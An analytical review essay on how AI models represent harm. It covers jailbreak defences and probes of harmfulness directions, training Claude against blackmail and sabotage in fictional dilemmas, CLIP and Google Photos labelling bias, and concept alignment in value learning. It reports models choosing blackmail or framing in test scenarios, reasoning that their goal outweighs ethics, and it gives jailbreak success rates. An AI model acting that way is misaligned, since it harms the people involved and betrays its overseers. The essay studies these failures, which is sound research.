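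The limits of HARC fit this reading. On one of the four jailbreaks, the original models represented neither harm nor refusal at the end of the request, and HARC reduced the jailbreak's success rate only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that their method strengthens existing recognition rather than creating it. In a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the same jailbreak's success rate fell from 69% to 24%, and the rates for the other three fell to under 1%. The team did not test HARC against attackers who know about it, and found that someone able to retrain the model can undo it fairly easily.

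Tying harmfulness to refusal could also cause problems that these tests don't measure. A model that checks messages for threats has to recognise a threat and then answer the question about it. The team's harmless questions don't test this, because a model can answer them without representing anything as harmful. The coupling may also make the harmfulness signal less useful as an independent check, since a monitor would be reading something closer to the model's decision.

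### What a direction does not establish

A difference of averages picks up every consistent difference between two sets of requests, including irrelevant ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found that whether a request ends with a full stop is enough to separate AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly. Latent Guard's recipe uses both collections and reads the last token of the request, where a full stop would be. Unless researchers remove the punctuation, a "harmfulness" direction could partly encode the full stop. But a full stop seems unlikely to make a model say that baking a cake causes harm, so the pushing experiment gives some protection against this error.

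Llorente-Saguer could still detect harmful requests in 12 small models after removing the punctuation. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples caught about 80% of harmful requests while flagging 1% of harmless ones. On a broader measure of how well it ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, the direction did as well in models altered to stop refusing as in the ordinary versions. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues that a model can still recognize harmful requests when it no longer refuses them.

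Two methods found different harmfulness directions, 73 degrees apart, in the same layer of the same model. One method took each activation's highest value across the request, and the other took the values at the last marker. Both directions separated harmful from harmless requests well, and removing the last-marker direction hardly affected detection by the other method. So an engineer who removed one harmfulness direction and saw no change in behaviour couldn't conclude that the model ignores harm.

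A probe can also succeed by learning the distinction itself rather than reading it from the network. Researchers check for this with a control task. They might toss a coin for every word in the dictionary, label each request by the result for its last word, and train the same probe to predict those labels. If a probe scores 95% on harm and 90% on the coin tosses, it can learn almost any labels, so the 95% is weak evidence about the network. It would be stronger evidence if the probe scored near 50% on the coin tosses. The check matters most for large, flexible probes, and less for a difference of two averages, which can memorise little.

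Even a probe that passes may have found information the model never uses. Researchers can test for this by changing the activations, but doing so can have side effects. A large enough change may put the network in a state that no real request would produce. In Llama, for example, CAST reduced successful jailbreaks by less than a fifth, while the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 58%. Tests of a direction are more convincing when they also report the effect on abilities that should have stayed the same.

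### Teaching reasons and teaching cases

Developers normally change a model's behaviour through training, without choosing which internal signal to alter. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training models at Anthropic to change their behaviour. The main test placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases.

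| Further training | Amount (million tokens) | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 | about 1% |

The second and third rows are the clearest comparison because the model behaves well in both sets of examples and the dilemmas are of the same kind. To produce the better set, the team gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open and respect established rules, then removed those instructions before training. The resulting answers discussed ethics more, though they may have improved in other ways too.

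The advice examples were the least like the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Even so, they worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times larger. The model trained on them also had the best overall score for misconduct on a separate, broader assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

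As a last step in preparing the training data, a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should act and why. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The model being trained evidently needed good answers to learn from, as well as questions about ethics.

Other results are less encouraging. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The effects tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and did not carry over to more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents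 about the constitution survived later training, but they chose later training that itself rewarded harmless behaviour, which is an easier test of whether the benefits last.

### Where the training made its change

The transcripts partly suggest that training on advice changed the models' decisions rather than their moral perception. Before training, models that chose blackmail often wrote something like the team's example, in which the model notes that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but proceeds because its assigned goal matters more. After training, models treated the same fact as decisive in their written reasoning. However, the text a model writes is an uncertain guide to what produced its action.

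A third possibility is that training changed which character the model was playing, but not how each character recognizes harm or responds to it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The team suspects that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in fiction would.

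Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations, all of which predict less blackmail. They say they don't have a complete explanation of the mechanism. Lindsey's observation doesn't show where the problem lies either, because a model that behaves well only in familiar settings may fail to recognise harm elsewhere, or may recognise it everywhere but have learned to act on it only in those settings.

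Researchers with access to the activations could compare the harmfulness signal before and after the advice training, at the point in the same transcript where the model is about to choose. If the signal was just as strong before training, better recognition of harm would probably not explain the training's effect. They could then strengthen the signal in the model from before this training. If its answers about harm changed but it continued to blackmail at the same rate, the fault would probably lie in how the model used what it had recognised.

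## Missing categories in image labelling and value learning

A language model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. An image classifier can fail in a similar way when its network has picked up a difference but has no label for it. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found that their image model CLIP often sorted photographs of children under crime-related or animal labels. Adding the label "child" to the list removed most of these errors without any change to the network.

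### A label for children

CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text. OpenAI trained them together on captioned pictures, so that a picture and its own caption get similar representations. Anyone can then turn CLIP into a classifier by typing a list of labels. The software measures how similar the picture is to each label and converts the results into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

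Here sₖ is the scaled similarity between the picture and label k, and the sum runs over every label on the list. The system picks the label with the largest share, even if none of the labels fits.

In an invented example, a photograph of a six-year-old has a similarity of 2 to "suspicious person" and 1 to "white man". If these are the only labels, "suspicious person" ranks first with 73%. If "child" is added with a similarity of 3, it ranks first with 67%, and "suspicious person" drops to 24% even though the photograph's similarities to the old labels haven't changed.

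In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran the test on 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces with recorded race, gender and age. Their list had 14 labels for men and women of seven racial groups, plus "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". The table shows the share of photographs given one of these last seven labels.

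| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding a label can only move photographs from the existing labels to the new one. The fall of 30.7 points among the youngest children in the table therefore consists entirely of photographs that CLIP matched more closely with "child" than with any other label. CLIP's representation already separated these children from adults, so changing the list of labels was enough. CLIP probably mislabelled them under the original list because every ordinary label for a person described an adult man or woman.

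Adding the label "child" made little difference for adults, and the small falls in their rows come from adults whom CLIP now labelled as children. The table doesn't show how many correctly labelled adults CLIP also switched to "child", so the downside of adding the label is unknown.

In another test in the same paper, a longer list of descriptions made CLIP much less accurate. CLIP chose the right description for surveillance camera images 91.8% of the time. When the list also included a nearly correct description, such as one with a red car instead of a white one, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the near miss 40.7% of the time. CLIP did little better than chance at detecting small details, such as a person standing in a corner. Rewording the labels is unlikely to fix this, because the representation probably lacks those details.

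Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, call the choice of labels "class design" and conclude that it can determine both how well a model performs and what biases it shows. Someone who types a list of labels for CLIP makes that choice, usually without seeing how the model's errors vary by age.

### Labels that no face can justify

Later models of the same kind have largely stopped confusing people with animals. *DataComp* (2023) repeated the experiment with crime-related and non-human labels in separate lists. Its models gave a non-human label to at most 0.1% of the faces in any group, compared with 4.9% of all faces for CLIP in 2021, though the separate lists make this comparison inexact. But one of its best models still gave crime-related labels to a significant share of people, and another, trained on data from other sources, was often worse.

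Better training should help a network label gorillas correctly, because a photograph shows whether its subject is a gorilla. A portrait doesn't show whether someone is a thief, so training should help less with that label, and the sensible fix is to remove it.

Removing the label leaves the association in the network. *What does CLIP know about a red circle* (2023) reports that drawing a circle around a person in an ordinary photograph made CLIP more likely to choose "missing person" or "suspected murderer". The researchers suspect that the training data included police images with people circled.

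### Google Photos without gorillas

In the 2021 test, CLIP gave non-human labels to 14.4% of the photographs of Black people and to at most 7.6% of those of any other group. Google Photos had made the same error in 2015, when the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the software from using the label.

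Two former employees later blamed the training data, which contained too few photographs of Black people, and said that too few employees had tried the feature before its release, according to The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). So the fault was in what the network had learned, but the quick fix changed the words it could output.

That repair lasted for years. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 images in which searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing, although the app found baboons and orangutans. Google confirmed that it was blocking the four words. In 2023, The New York Times tried 44 images, and searches for baboons and orangutans also failed. Apple's app had the same gap. Google has since brought its Gemini models into photo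 search, so the results may differ now.

By 2023 the network could probably recognise the animals. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, which searches the web with a picture, it returned photographs of other gorillas but gave no label. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of labelling apes and monkeys "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while". Removing it is reasonable as a decision about losses. Few people need to find gorillas among their photographs, but labelling a person as one repeats an old racist insult, and with billions of users, even very rare mistakes will happen to someone.

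The same repair would not fix a product that has to detect people. The New York Times reports that, years after the Photos incident, an internal test of Google's Nest security camera found that it mistook some Black people for animals. Google fixed the problem before users had access to the product. Deleting the label "animal" would have prevented the insult, but the camera could still have failed to report a person at the door. A car that made the same mistake might brake too late for someone, whatever labels it used.

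### Mistaking ignorance for preference

Anyone can read an image classifier's list of labels and look for what is missing. A missing category is harder to find when a program tries to learn people's values from their behaviour, because it may be missing from the program's assumptions about how those people see the world.

Inverse reinforcement learning runs reinforcement learning backwards and infers from someone's behaviour what they find rewarding. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in the first version of *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of a program that sees someone avoid spinach at home and can then predict that they will avoid it in a restaurant. The usual calculation applies Bayes' rule:

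$$P(R\mid\zeta)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_t \pi_{R,T}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here ζ is the observed behaviour, R is a guess about what the person wants, and T describes where each action leads. The term π is the probability that someone who wants R, and who plans with T, would take action aₜ in situation sₜ. Standard methods use the true T, which assumes that the person knows how the world works. People often plan with a simplified picture instead, which the final version of the paper, Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024), calls a construal. They propose inferring the construal, written T̃, together with the reward:

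$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\;\propto\;P(R,\tilde T)\prod_t \pi_{R,\tilde T}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

In the paper's main example, Alice wants coffee and would much rather go to a family bakery than to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through a building, and she doesn't realise that the building is unlocked. She goes to the fast-food restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

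An example with invented numbers shows how the two methods differ. Suppose an observer watches Alice in three neighbourhoods. In two, the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and she buys fast food. In the third, the bakery is on the street, and she goes to it. The observer assumes that Alice picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places, and always goes to the fast-food restaurant when she thinks it is the only one she can reach.

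| Alice prefers | She knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of her three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 1 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |

An observer who considers only the rows marked "Yes" concludes with 95% confidence that Alice prefers fast food. An observer who starts by treating all four rows as equally likely concludes with 91% confidence that she prefers the bakery. Both saw the same trips and calculated correctly, but the first had no category for a person who doesn't know about the doors.

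Rane and colleagues simulated this with small mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks, some with notches that a traveller could walk through. When a simulated traveller preferred the pink goal but didn't understand notches, it reached that goal in only one of three mazes. The standard learner confidently but wrongly inferred that the traveller preferred yellow. The learner that inferred construal and reward together correctly inferred a preference for pink, and it did as well as the standard learner when travellers understood notches.

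In a forum comment, xuan, a doctoral student at MIT, points to earlier work on this idea by Reddy, Dragan and Levine. Their paper, *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, uses people's behaviour to detect where their model of the world may differ from a robot's.

### How bad the mistake can get

Rane and colleagues also give a formula for the largest possible cost of ignoring the construal:

$$\lvert v_{\text{joint}}-v_{\text{standard}}\rvert\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

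The left side is the difference between the total rewards that the two learners' behaviour would earn in the real world. On the right, R_max is the largest reward for one step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The last factor is the largest gap between what an action does and what the person thinks it does. Rane and colleagues conclude that the risk grows rapidly with each of these quantities. For example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the limit by 110.

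But the formula is an upper limit, and for Alice it is too loose to be informative. If she thinks an open door is locked, the last factor is at its maximum of 2. With γ = 0.9, the formula then allows a difference of up to 180 times R_max, although no two ways of behaving can differ by more than 20 times R_max at that γ. The formula does show that a small mismatch can cause only limited harm when future rewards count for little. The mazes are better evidence that ignoring the construal leads to wrong conclusions.

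### What people infer from the same mazes

The team then showed 100 people replays of the travellers and asked them whether each traveller knew about the notches and preferred the pink goal.

| Traveller | People who inferred the preference correctly |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
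| Doesn't understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |

The standard learner fails on the case in the last row. Most people got it right, so they evidently allowed for what the traveller didn't know, although the question about notches hinted at the explanation. The paper reports that people's answers correlated more closely with the joint learner's (0.97) than with the standard learner's (0.76), but the reported p-values imply that each correlation was calculated from only four averages, one for each kind of traveller.

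Allowing for ignorance makes preferences harder to infer, because the learner has more ways to explain the same behaviour. If the observer had seen Alice only in neighbourhoods with closed courtyards, the joint method would give a 65% chance that she prefers fast food after one trip to the fast-food restaurant, and still 65% after three. More trips don't help, because if Alice thinks the buildings are locked, she would do the same thing whatever she preferred. The observer has to see her somewhere her beliefs about the world make no difference, as in the third neighbourhood, or tell her about the door and watch what she does next.

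### Learning which actions are alike

A program that learns from people's ratings has to guess what a rating of one action implies about others. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of a robot that is penalised for stealing candy. The robot should then avoid other actions that people consider similar, without having to try each one first.

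The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were, and another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, fairness, honesty and loyalty. The learning program, or agent, then made 1,000 choices. Each time, it picked one of ten actions and received a score close to the average human rating. It practised on 25 of the actions, and the researchers later tested it on the other 25 without letting it learn any more.

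Each agent had a fixed table of how similar the actions were to each other, and used it to predict ratings. For two rated actions and one new one, the paper's simplified formula is:

$$\hat y=\frac{c_g\,(y_0+y_1)}{\sigma^2+c_p}$$

Here ŷ is the predicted rating of the new action, and y₀ and y₁ are the ratings of the other two, all measured from a neutral point. The new action's similarity to each of the other two is c_g, the similarity between those two is c_p, and an action's similarity to itself is σ².

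Suppose σ² is 1, c_p is 0.6, and the agent has tried two kinds of theft, both rated 20, which is 30 points below a neutral 50. If the table gives a third kind of theft a similarity of 0.8 to the others, the agent predicts a rating of 20 for it. If the similarity is 0.2, the agent predicts 42.5 and would prefer the theft to a harmless action for which it predicts 40.

The team measured how human-like the tables from 20 language models were by computing each table's rank correlation with people's similarity ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked all the pairs in the same order as people did. The scores ranged from 0.06 for Doc2Vec, an older text model, to 0.40 for GPT-4.

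On the 25 new actions, agents with more human-like tables did better. For morality, the table's score correlated at 0.63 with the average rating of the agent's choices and at −0.69 with the number of bad choices (those rated below 50). The average rating improved on nine of the ten scales. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because how difficult an action is depends on who is doing it.

More capable language models may also have more human-like tables, so capability could explain some of this. To check, the team gradually blended people's similarity ratings into each model's table. Performance rose for every model, which is stronger evidence because it compares each model with itself.

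An artificial version of the experiment gave similar results, but it shows less because the team calculated the perfect table directly from the scores that the agent had to learn. An agent with that table already had much of the answer. The team then made the table worse by replacing some of the scores with random ones. The more useful finding is that an agent with a bad enough table did worse than a standard method that uses no table and learns about each action separately.

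### Fewer severe mistakes, and sometimes more mild ones

During learning, agents with more human-like tables made slightly *more* bad choices on four scales (morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty), with correlations of about 0.10 to 0.22. Their average ratings were still higher. Wynn and colleagues found that these agents took more actions rated just below 50 but far fewer rated near 0.

Whether that counts as safer depends on how mistakes are measured. For example, one agent might make 30 choices rated 48, while another makes five rated 2. The first makes six times as many bad choices, but its total shortfall below 50 is 60 points, compared with 240 for the second. For a robot that learns among people, the total shortfall matters more than the number of bad choices, and the number of severe mistakes would have been a better main measure than the number of choices below 50.

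A control experiment tested whether human-like similarity helps with every learning task. The team built a second table that treated two actions as similar if their descriptions had similar lengths, and also had agents learn description length instead of a human judgement.

| Table based on | Agent learns | Bad choices while practising | Bad choices among new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | Morality | 38 | 18 |
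| Length | Morality | 594 | 438 |
| People's ratings | Length | 72 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 31 | 531 |

During training, each agent did best with the table that suited its task. The length table almost prevented moral learning, because a theft and a kindness counted as alike in it if their descriptions were equally long. It did poorly on new actions even at predicting length, which the team attributes to a few unlucky divisions of the actions.

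### When human concepts carry prejudice

A human-like table spreads prejudice the same way it spreads a good lesson. If the people who rate similarity think a man in a hood outside a shop is much like a man planning a robbery, a penalty for the robbery also lowers the rating of the man in the hood. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, a Google spokesperson explaining a labelling error told AlgorithmWatch that "an accurate model may learn or even amplify problematic pre-existing biases" in its data.

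Such associations can be present even when a model's most probable labels are unobjectionable. Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. When they kept only labels with a probability of at least 4%, the leading labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At a threshold of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

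This objection applies fully to Wynn and colleagues' method, because the agent adopts people's similarity judgments and acts on them. Wynn and colleagues note that their ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States and don't represent everyone. The objection applies less to Rane and colleagues' method, because their learner can work out that Alice believes a door is locked while knowing that it is open. It could likewise work out that someone avoids a shop because of a false belief about the owner, without adopting that belief.

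Somebody still has to decide which beliefs are false, which is easy for a belief about a door and much harder for one about a moral category. A learner could also mistake contempt for ignorance, and so credit a person who despises the shop's owner with better values than they have.

### Concepts first, or concepts and values together

Rane, Bruna and colleagues, in *Concept Alignment*, argue that AI systems and people must align the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can attempt to align their values. People may not learn concepts before values, however. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), a self-described speculative essay, proposes that human values are mainly concepts learned through language and tied to behaviour by association and reward. On this view, a child might well learn what stealing is and that it is wrong in the same conversations.

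The experiments don't support a strict order either. The successful learner in the mazes had to infer construals and rewards at the same time, because Alice's trip to the bakery on the street is evidence about what she wants, which is in turn evidence about what she didn't know in the other neighbourhoods. Wynn and colleagues kept each agent's table fixed, so they could not see whether ratings would have improved it. "Prerequisite" is defensible in a weaker sense, because a program that is wrong about what someone believes can draw the wrong conclusion about what they value, however much of their behaviour it observes.

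People's values can also help them notice which concepts are missing. OpenAI's researchers added the category "child" because they had treated crime-related and animal labels as harmful, broken these errors down by age, and found that people under 20 received such labels most often. A team that cared only about overall accuracy would have had less reason to check for this pattern.

### From fifty actions to real people

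Both sets of experiments are small. The travellers in the mazes could misunderstand only one thing, and the researchers told the program what it was. If a person may or may not notice each of ten features, there are 1,024 possible construals, and with 30 features there are about a billion. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-written model like theirs would not be enough in the real world, and that the method needs ways of searching much larger sets of construals.

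Current language models may face a different difficulty. Wynn and colleagues also had nine of them choose actions directly from the descriptions and past scores. Most averaged less than one immoral choice while learning, and the link between human-like similarity judgments and performance almost vanished, with correlations of 0.10 for the average rating and −0.16 for immoral choices. The team attributes this to the models' extensive training on human preferences. A model that can already predict how most people rate theft has little to gain from more human-like similarity judgments.

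A model may gain more from human-like similarity tables when it serves someone whose judgements are unusual. The experiments averaged about 20 people's ratings for each action, which hides unusual judgements. The tables helped with new actions on every scale except difficulty, where people differ most obviously. A harder test would take both the similarities and the ratings from one individual, and check whether a model that starts with the average judgements learns that person's values with fewer severe mistakes.
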